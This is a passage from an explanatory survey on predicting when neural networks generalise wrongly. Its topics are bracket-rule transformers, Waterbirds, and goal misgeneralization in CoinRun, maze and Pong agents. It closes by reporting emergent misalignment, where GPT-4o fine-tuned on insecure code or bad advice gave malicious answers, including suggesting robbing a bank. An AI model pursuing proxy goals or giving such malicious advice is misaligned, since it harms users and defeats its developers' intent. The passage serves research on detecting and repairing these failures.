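The developer knows the weights but has to separate the core direction from the spurious one. The developer can't do this from the averages alone if the data are fully ambiguous, because comparing waterbirds on water with landbirds on land gives only the sum Δc + Δs. In the example, that sum is (2, 4), which doesn't show how much comes from the bird.

If the background shifts the activations by the same amount for both labels, the developer can estimate Δs with only one minority group, using the label that appears on both backgrounds. Park and colleagues tested their training penalty on coloured digits with one of the four groups missing. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for group DRO. If two groups are missing, the developer has to get the direction from another source, such as a sparse autoencoder feature that someone has recognised as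 the background.

The forecast also assumes that the features respond to unfamiliar combinations as they did to familiar ones. This seems reasonable for Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a composite image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A developer could therefore estimate the score for a duck in a meadow by adding the scores for a duck on a grey background and an empty meadow. This estimate could be badly wrong for a network that combines bird and background in a more complicated way.

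Finally, forecasting average accuracy requires knowing each group's share of the new data. Worst-group accuracy can be forecast without those shares, but it may greatly understate average accuracy when the worst group is rare.

### Bracket strings that fit two rules

Researchers can avoid some of these requirements by training many networks on the same ambiguous task, seeing how each behaves on unfamiliar data, and looking for internal signs that go with each behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, which had to label strings of opening and closing brackets as true or false.

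Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule labels a string true if o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Every training string either satisfies both rules, like "(())", or satisfies neither, like "()))", with half of each kind. The unfamiliar test set consists of 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest properly. All of them are true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule. The researchers treat "false" as correct, so accuracy on this set measures how closely a network follows the nesting rule.

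They varied the number of layers from one to three, the number of attention heads per layer, and the weight decay. For each combination they trained 15 networks with different random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings but differed widely on unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six followed the counting rule perfectly, while only 28 applied the nesting rule to at least 90% of the strings. Eighteen one-layer networks followed neither rule on these strings and answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. That shortcut would fail on many familiar strings, so the networks must have used a different method there.

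### Attention heads as a sign of the rule

An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets one position in a string draw information from others. It gives each earlier position a weight, and positions with larger weights contribute more information. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the marker that ends each string, where the network produces its answer.

The researchers call a position a violation if o(j) < c(j). In "())(", the running difference between opening and closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, so only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions, whichever group has the larger weights. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

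Most of these heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head gives more weight to positions that resemble the last position, so it gives more weight to violations if the string ends on a violation and to the other positions if it doesn't. Of the networks with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% had sign-matching heads but no violation-detecting heads, 9% had the reverse, and 8% had both.

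Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head labelled most unfamiliar strings according to the nesting rule. The absence of such a head was a less reliable predictor, because 32% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had none.

Li and colleagues report the AUC for distinguishing nesting networks from the rest among networks held out from the analysis, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One predictor used the presence of a hierarchical head. Another was a statistical model fitted to simple summaries of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, without using the nesting rule. A third used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay.

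| Predictor | AUC on random held-out networks | AUC on an unseen combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention summaries | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already trained and tested similar networks, the training settings are a better predictor of which rule a network learns than its attention heads are. The heads are useful when the settings are new. The 0.85 figure probably also includes some easy cases, since no one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

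The held-out test does not evaluate how the researchers chose what to look for. They knew both candidate rules and based their definition of a hierarchical head on one of them. The attention summaries did slightly better without that definition, but fitting them required networks whose rule was already known.

### Heads that predict a rule and weaken it

To test the obvious explanation, that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention weights with equal weights on all earlier positions. The heads can then no longer track violations, although a transformer can in principle still follow the nesting rule with equal weights.

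For this analysis, the heads were classified by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. As expected, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more, so these heads weaken rule-following even though their presence predicts it. The effects were in the same direction but smaller when heads were changed one at a time, or when each head's weights were replaced with its average pattern.

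The definition of a sign-matching head suggests a possible reason. Every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is never a violation. On "())(", a sign-matching head therefore gives most of its weight to the first, second and fourth positions and little to the third, which breaks the nesting rule. Equal weights would make the third position easier to detect. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that such heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network, made the heads more common.

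A forecast can only use heads' behaviour on familiar strings. When the researchers classified heads this way, removing the attention patterns of either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The heads used for the forecast therefore partly differ from those that produce the reversal, which makes the result narrower than it first appears.

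The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average. Across networks, its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, a feature may still matter on unfamiliar data when ablating it doesn't change a network's accuracy on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that networks have several ways of reaching the right answer on familiar data, some of which fail on unfamiliar data.

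### Turning statements into questions

The analysis was repeated on 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. Making a question from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" requires moving "does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which here is "doesn't". The two rules give the same answer on every training sentence.

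The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had one. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85% of all the networks that did. The percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head mostly followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. About two thirds of all the networks did, so finding the head improves the forecast only modestly. But the networks differ essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings would not help predict which ones follow the rule.

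Removing the attention pattern from these heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads predict the rule but apparently do not affect it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket networks as "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this conclusion. They find that features with a causal role in producing correct answers predict errors most reliably. But they study a single language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and try to predict which of its answers are wrong.

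In one task, the model must determine whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. A simple causal account of a correct solution has two intermediate results: whether the price is above the lower amount, and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers take such accounts from earlier work and use a training procedure to find a subspace of the activations that holds each intermediate result.

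The procedure takes activations r₁ and r₂ from two inputs and replaces the part of r₁ that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of r₂:

r = (I − QᵀQ)r₁ + QᵀQr₂,

where the rows of Q span the subspace. It adjusts Q until the model's output changes as the causal account predicts. If the second price is too high and the first is not, for instance, the replacement should turn a "yes" into a "no".

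Counterfactual simulation estimates how likely a model's answer to a new input is to be correct. It copies the contents of the subspace from that input into several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly, then measures how often the output matches what the causal account predicts. For example, if the answer to the new input was "no" and copying produces "no" in nine of ten familiar inputs, the subspace seems to hold a clear intermediate result, and the method assigns the answer a high probability of being correct. If copying produces "no" in only four of ten, the answer probably came about in some other way, and the method assigns it a lower probability.

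Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks with two kinds of distribution shift each, such as adding typing errors or changing the language of the names in a sentence. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten tests. When they changed the currency in the price task, counterfactual simulation reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for both the model's own confidence and a probe trained to detect errors from the activations at the end of the prompt. That probe had reached 0.96 on familiar prices. Evidently, a feature can correlate with errors on familiar inputs but stop correlating when something irrelevant changes.

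The model's confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.93 compared with 0.86) in one test, where the researchers lengthened the prompts of an instruction-following task.

The method requires a causal account of the task, familiar examples with known answers, and a run of the model on each new input. Developers can use it to warn users about particular answers, but not to determine beforehand how many answers will be wrong.

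### Predicting a failure and causing one

The two studies compare different things. The bracket study compares many networks to identify which ones learned the nesting rule. A head can help identify them without carrying out the rule, as long as the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the head. Similarly, the number of fire engines at a fire predicts the damage, although sending fewer would make the damage worse.

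Huang and colleagues compare answers from a single network with fixed weights, so the difference between right and wrong answers must arise while the network processes the input. If a correct solution depends on an intermediate result, a network that fails to compute it will often answer incorrectly, whatever the currency or language.

Neither study claims that the activations that affect a model's answer are always the ones that predict its errors. Huang and colleagues found some activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs poorly. They suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always read the price correctly and make mistakes only when comparing it with the limits. Changing the model's internal representation of the price would then change its answer, but checking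 that representation would never reveal an error.

A developer repairing a bracket network to follow the counting rule might remove its sign-matching heads because they correlate with the nesting rule, but this would strengthen that rule. A good predictor is therefore only a candidate for ablation, and the developer still has to test the ablation on inputs where the two rules disagree.

### Forecasts for a single model

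Even the best of these predictors is of limited use to a developer who has only one network. Li and colleagues could tell what the hierarchical heads indicate because they had already tested hundreds of similar networks on unfamiliar strings. They acknowledge that such conditions may not hold for real models, where the possible rules are often unknown and a single head tends to matter less. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise calls detecting generalisation failures a "significant challenge" for current interpretability.

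Some newer methods need no data from the new setting. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a circuit for each class in each of several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They compare the circuits from two domains and compute

score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes.

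If the same-class similarities are 0.8 and 0.7 and the others are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is the difference between their averages, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Across 48 image classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a domain left out of training, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. With only one training domain, the score's correlation was between about 0.39 and 0.52 on the three image collections tested.

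Banerjee and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier must have stable and distinct circuits, but not that a classifier with such circuits is robust. They assume that higher scores go with higher accuracy on new domains, and could check this only on classifiers whose accuracy there was known. The assumption, like the stability rule of Anani and colleagues, could fail for a spurious cue that accompanies the label in every training domain.

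Measuring internals also has a cheaper competitor. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use only a model's outputs. For chest X-rays, they compare two images of the same patient and two images of different patients, then compute

score = 1 − (average squared difference for the same patient) / (average squared difference for different patients).

A high score means the model's outputs change little between images of the same patient. Among 44 chest X-ray models, the score had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 with performance on three collections from other hospitals. Computing it takes about 12 seconds per model. However, performance on the original hospital's data correlated with performance on those collections about as strongly. The score may also miss cues that stay the same for each patient. If a patient's X-rays all come from one machine, a model that recognises the machine will also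 give consistent outputs.

Both scores rank models but don't give their error rates. Mahbub and Biswas derive an approximate upper limit on the error, whose first term is 4(1 − S)/S for a score of S. Even for the highest score among the 44 models, 0.805, this term is 97%, so the limit gives almost no information about how often any of them will fail.

| Method | What it predicts | What it needs besides the model |
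|---|---|---|
| Error formula (Park and colleagues) | Error rate in the worst group | Separate core and spurious directions, and the noise within groups |
| Hierarchical heads (Li and colleagues) | Which rule a network follows | Similar networks with known behaviour |
| Counterfactual simulation (Huang and colleagues) | Which answers are wrong | The new inputs, checked familiar examples and a causal account of the task |
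| Circuit similarity (Banerjee and colleagues) | Ranking of classifiers | Images from several training domains |
| Output consistency (Mahbub and Biswas) | Ranking of classifiers | Pairs of images of the same patient or class |

Only the formula would give an error rate for a single network before anyone has seen data from the new setting, and it has not passed a test of that ability. To run one, researchers would measure the network's features, record the expected error for each missing group, and only then collect examples from those groups.

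A small direct test may also make the forecast unnecessary. If the true error rate is 76%, as in the worked example, a developer can estimate it to within about eight percentage points using 100 labelled counterexamples. The forecast is therefore most useful when the developer cannot obtain even that many, but that is also when it is hardest to check.

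## CoinRun: an agent that learned to go right instead of to the coin

A network that chooses actions can also learn to rely on a cue that merely coincided with success in training. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and sometimes receives a reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The reward guides training much as a label does, but it doesn't show which action was right at each step. The agent may make hundreds of moves before it receives any reward.

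An agent that plays the same few levels can memorise the moves. To prevent this, many training games use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level at random. In one such game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps past enemies and traps to reach a coin. The layout changes from level to level, but the coin is always at the right end. Going to the coin and going right therefore earn the same reward on every level, so the training data can't distinguish between the two goals, no matter how many levels there are.

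### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and traps, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

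Going right was a proxy goal, an outcome that an agent pursues because it coincided with reward in training, even though it is not the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations where it differs from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They count a level as goal misgeneralization if the agent misses the coin but still reaches the end.

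An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so its raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin on 59.1% of them, while a program that chose at random between three rightward moves collected it on 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters and traps.

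Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate differently, by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this estimate implies, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

They also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had the coin in a random place. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and randomising it in more levels reduced it further. If these agents also had 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. The CelebA portraits include a similar number of counterexamples, 1,387 blond men, but networks trained on them still relied on gender. Evidently, the number of counterexamples alone does not determine what a network will learn.

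In a second game, the agent was a mouse in a maze and the reward was cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the corner, and varied the size of the region. The agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

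In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Collecting keys had never been perfectly correlated with reward, unlike going right in CoinRun.

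### The same kind of failure in other systems

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found similar failures in other systems. One of their agents collected apples in a grid world while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, then tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it still collected shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

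They also found an example without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

Shah and colleagues require that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, for example after a small amount of further training. Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether the agent's path τ looks like goal-directed behaviour. They compare two probabilities:

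p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum covers the reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing. The second covers devices d, which are fixed rules for reacting to what is immediately in view. The weights η are the prior probabilities of the reward functions and devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting but p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

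They checked this definition on artificial paths through a grid. It gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the wrong square came from an agent, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The calculation is impractical in most real environments. It also uses only behaviour, so it can classify a failure that has already happened but cannot predict one from the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels.

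### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

Agents like these have two outputs. The actor, or policy, gives a probability for each action. The critic, or value function, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and training uses this estimate to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the coin affected the critic's estimates by comparing them on images from different parts of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference anywhere.

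They then changed the wall at the end so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed those estimates would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

A developer who inspected only the critic would have correctly predicted that the agent would ignore the coin, but wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall. The actor's proxy goal seems to have been moving right, which was neither the critic's goal nor the intended one. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires examining the part that chooses its actions.

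### Could the training levels have given a warning?

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent in detail in *Understanding RL Vision*, before the coin experiment. They used attribution, which divides an output among the features that contributed to it. They divided the critic's value estimate among the activations in one layer using integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues used to find gender features. The attributions add up to the difference between the estimate for an image and the estimate when all those activations are zero.

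They then grouped activations with similar contributions into a few directions and looked at the images that activated each direction most strongly. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found directions for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left and several other objects. As expected, coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it. The interface also helped explain mistakes. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape beside a wall activated the coin feature.

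To test these interpretations, they ablated a chosen feature by editing the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored the feature's direction. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
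| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures that its feature's name suggested. Right-moving enemies also caused more failures after the second edit, possibly because enemies can change direction. However, the buzzsaw edit increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% without damaging other abilities.

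These edits are good evidence that the hazard features affected the agent's behaviour. But the positive attribution for coins would have been falsely reassuring about the agent's goal. When researchers later moved the coin, this network also ran past it.

Hilton and colleagues noticed part of the problem, pointing out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which can make attributions misleading. Suppose the value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The total would be the same on every training level, but a coin away from the wall would add one point in the first case and three in the second.

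Even a correct attribution for the coin would not have been enough to show what the agent was heading for, because it applied to the value estimate, not to the agent's actions. The method also works on action probabilities, but on ordinary levels the correct action near the end is to move right, whether the agent is heading for the coin or the wall.

Another simple test would have been to remove the coin feature and run the agent on ordinary training levels. If the agent still completed nearly all of them, it evidently did not need that feature to succeed, and the developer would have had a warning using only training levels. This would not have proved that the agent would ignore a coin elsewhere, because the network might have had a second way to detect coins, as it did with buzzsaws. The developer would also have had to suspect that the agent might not need the coin, and by then it would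 have been easier to move the coin and watch what the agent did.

### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could interpret the object features only because the game levels varied so much. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually forms interpretable features at a given level of detail, such as whole objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, which would explain why the clearest features were for objects. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and features for these were harder to interpret.

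To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features responded consistently to the same objects and had sensible attributions. The figures in the table are averages over the two networks, and those in the last column are also averaged over the two researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
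|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The network trained on 100 levels seems to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The two researchers' ratings were subjective and often differed widely. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues therefore consider the hypothesis highly unproven.

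The coin experiment shows the limits of this kind of diversity. Training on a hundred thousand varied layouts can help an agent learn skills that transfer to new levels, and perhaps give it more readable features. But the agent can't learn from those layouts whether to follow the coin or the wall if the two are always together. The coin's position has to vary as well. For the same reason, the diversity hypothesis gives little basis for expecting separate features for the coin and the end of the level.

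### Signals that came too late

An agent might not need the right goal if it could recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels where the coin had been moved, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action.

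Five of the signals for asking came from the agent's action probabilities, such as how spread out they were or how probable the most likely action was. The researchers set the thresholds from ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask for help if the probability of its most likely action fell below the 20th percentile of its training values. With any of the five signals, the agent performed better than it did without help. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

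They also trained an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary inputs look like and gives unusual ones a high score. It worked better on the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer than on the raw images, but its requests did not coincide with the coin appearing. Asking at random moments worked about as well as this detector and better than any of the five signals from the action probabilities, probably because many of the random requests came before the agent had missed the coin.

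To test whether better timing was possible, they trained two helper networks on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the raw image. It handed control to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the first agent's activations, and handed over control 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. This second helper did so mostly near ledges, where coins often appeared in the test levels. Both helpers did far better than the earlier methods, so even a high success rate was not evidence that the activations contained information about the coin.

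Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the activations might have contained information about the coin that the second helper failed to use. Training a linear probe to find the coin in the same activations would test this more directly. Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature in their agent, but in an earlier layer of a different network. An agent could detect the coin in its middle layers and lose the information before it chooses an action.

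If the coin is absent from the last activations, the repair that worked on Waterbirds, Deep Feature Reweighting, could not work here. Suppose two images x and x′ differ only in where the coin is, and the network turns both into the same activations, h(x) = h(x′). Then for any new weights w,

w·h(x) = w·h(x′),

so the agent must treat the two images alike. Adding features from earlier layers might help if the coin is still present there. Reweighting the original training levels could not help at all, because none of them has the coin away from the end. Mixing in 2% of randomised levels from the start is different, because those levels can influence what the whole network learns to represent.

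### A maze agent that tracks the cheese

The maze agents from the same study behave less consistently. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner.

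They concentrated on about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The model used the layout of the maze, not the network's activations, and the researchers had fitted it to other mazes in which the agent's choices were known. Its accuracy still shows that the agent's choice depends on the situation.

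About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

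Changing a single one of the network's 32,768 activations at this point was often enough to redirect the agent. The researchers set one entry of one channel to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the target,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which does not automatically fall as paths get longer. Two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score over all targets was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

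The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and a similar vector for the top right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and adding the corner vector made it more likely to go to the corner. Correcting its behaviour would mean producing the opposite effects, but adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

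The maze agent may represent the cheese because reaching the corner was not always enough to earn the reward in training, where the cheese could be on any free square in the corner region. During CoinRun training, an agent that ran right until it hit the wall would always get the coin. A little variation in the reward's location may therefore produce a feature for the intended goal without making the agent pursue that goal consistently.

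### Choosing between two possible rewards

Armstrong and colleagues repaired a CoinRun agent using test levels without rewards. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is related to the approach of Lee and colleagues, who trained several output layers to disagree on unlabelled images. After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with images from training and produced two possible reward functions. Both fitted the training levels, but one rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.

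A person then looked at an image that each function scored highly and chose the function that rewarded the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved, using the chosen function as its reward. On 50,000 test levels, it collected the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that used the average of the two functions, so that no person had to choose, reached 65.4%.

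Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved, which seems too strong because the agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels. They do not give a result for an agent that received the true reward on the same levels, so it is unclear how many of the misses come from a wrong goal and how many from ordinary accidents. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

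ACE used no new rewards, but it needed levels where the coin was not at the end and a person who knew which of the two was the intended goal. Unlabelled levels can be enough to separate two possible goals, but not to show which one is intended.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze, tested them in more than 10 million episodes, and found that this explanation was too simple.

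A computer image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green values. Suppose the background is black and the agent uses only the green values. It cannot detect a red line, but it can detect a yellow gem, so it will go to the gem. An observer might conclude that the agent prefers yellow, although it never compares the two colours.

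The experiments partly support this account. On black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). Some agents did not fit the pattern, so the choice between red and green values is probably not the whole explanation.

These preferences also changed with the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it is trained on. Among agents trained identically except for the seed, some preferred a green line to a yellow gem and others preferred the gem. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A forecast based on the features of one trained agent may therefore fail for another that differs only in its seed.

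### Pong: a shortcut that inspection revealed

In all the CoinRun and maze studies that looked for a proxy goal inside an agent, the researchers already knew how the agent failed. Hilton and colleagues did not know, and they missed the failure when they inspected their agent. They correctly predicted which hazards their edits would make more dangerous, as tests confirmed. Mini and colleagues likewise tested predictions about the effects of changing the cheese channels. Both groups were predicting the effects of interventions, but warning of the failure would have required predicting that the agent would fail on unfamiliar levels.

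Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came closer to such a warning in the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Their agents can use only concepts that a person can read. One stage lists the objects and their properties, a second calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree chooses the action. The researchers build the tree by training a small neural network on these concepts and converting its behaviour into explicit rules.

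The tree showed that the agent mostly ignored the ball and chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. The researchers then found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation of over 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

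They then tested the agent on a version of Pong in which the opponent still played but was invisible. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. Maps of the image regions that influenced those networks had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. As with the coin, it was falsely reassuring to see the intended cue highlighted on a map.

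Here the inspection revealed the dependence, and the altered game then confirmed it. The inspection did not predict how far the scores would fall. Delfosse and colleagues repaired the problem simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use. The resulting agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent.

Their method avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting activations, because people choose the concepts before training. The researchers also gave the agents nearly perfect information about the objects, taken from the game's memory instead of its images. A shortcut that depends on something outside the chosen concepts, such as a pattern in the background, could not appear in the tree.

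Whether the opponent's paddle is a spurious cue also depends on the intended use. In ordinary Pong the paddle always follows the ball, so an agent that watches the paddle can play well. Relying on the paddle becomes a problem only if the agent faces an opponent that moves differently or is out of sight.

The readable agent still helped explain the ordinary networks, since both failed after the same change to the game. Developers could train such an agent to find shortcuts that an environment offers, then test for each one in the agent they plan to use. They would need to test that agent directly because agents trained on the same game may learn different shortcuts.

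## Fine-tuned language models: removing unwanted concepts during training

Developers often adapt a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a few thousand examples. The model can also learn unintended behavior from these examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a side effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice about other subjects has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

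The training data are ambiguous, much like the biographies of male professors and female nurses, because every answer contains insecure code and could also have come from someone who wants to do harm. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, emergent misalignment did not appear. A developer who has not foreseen such a side effect has no examples of it to train against.

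In most of these experiments, the narrow task is harmful. The researchers count insecure code or bad advice as success on the task because they want to know whether a method can preserve the narrow behavior while preventing the broad one.

### Ablating a concept while the model learns

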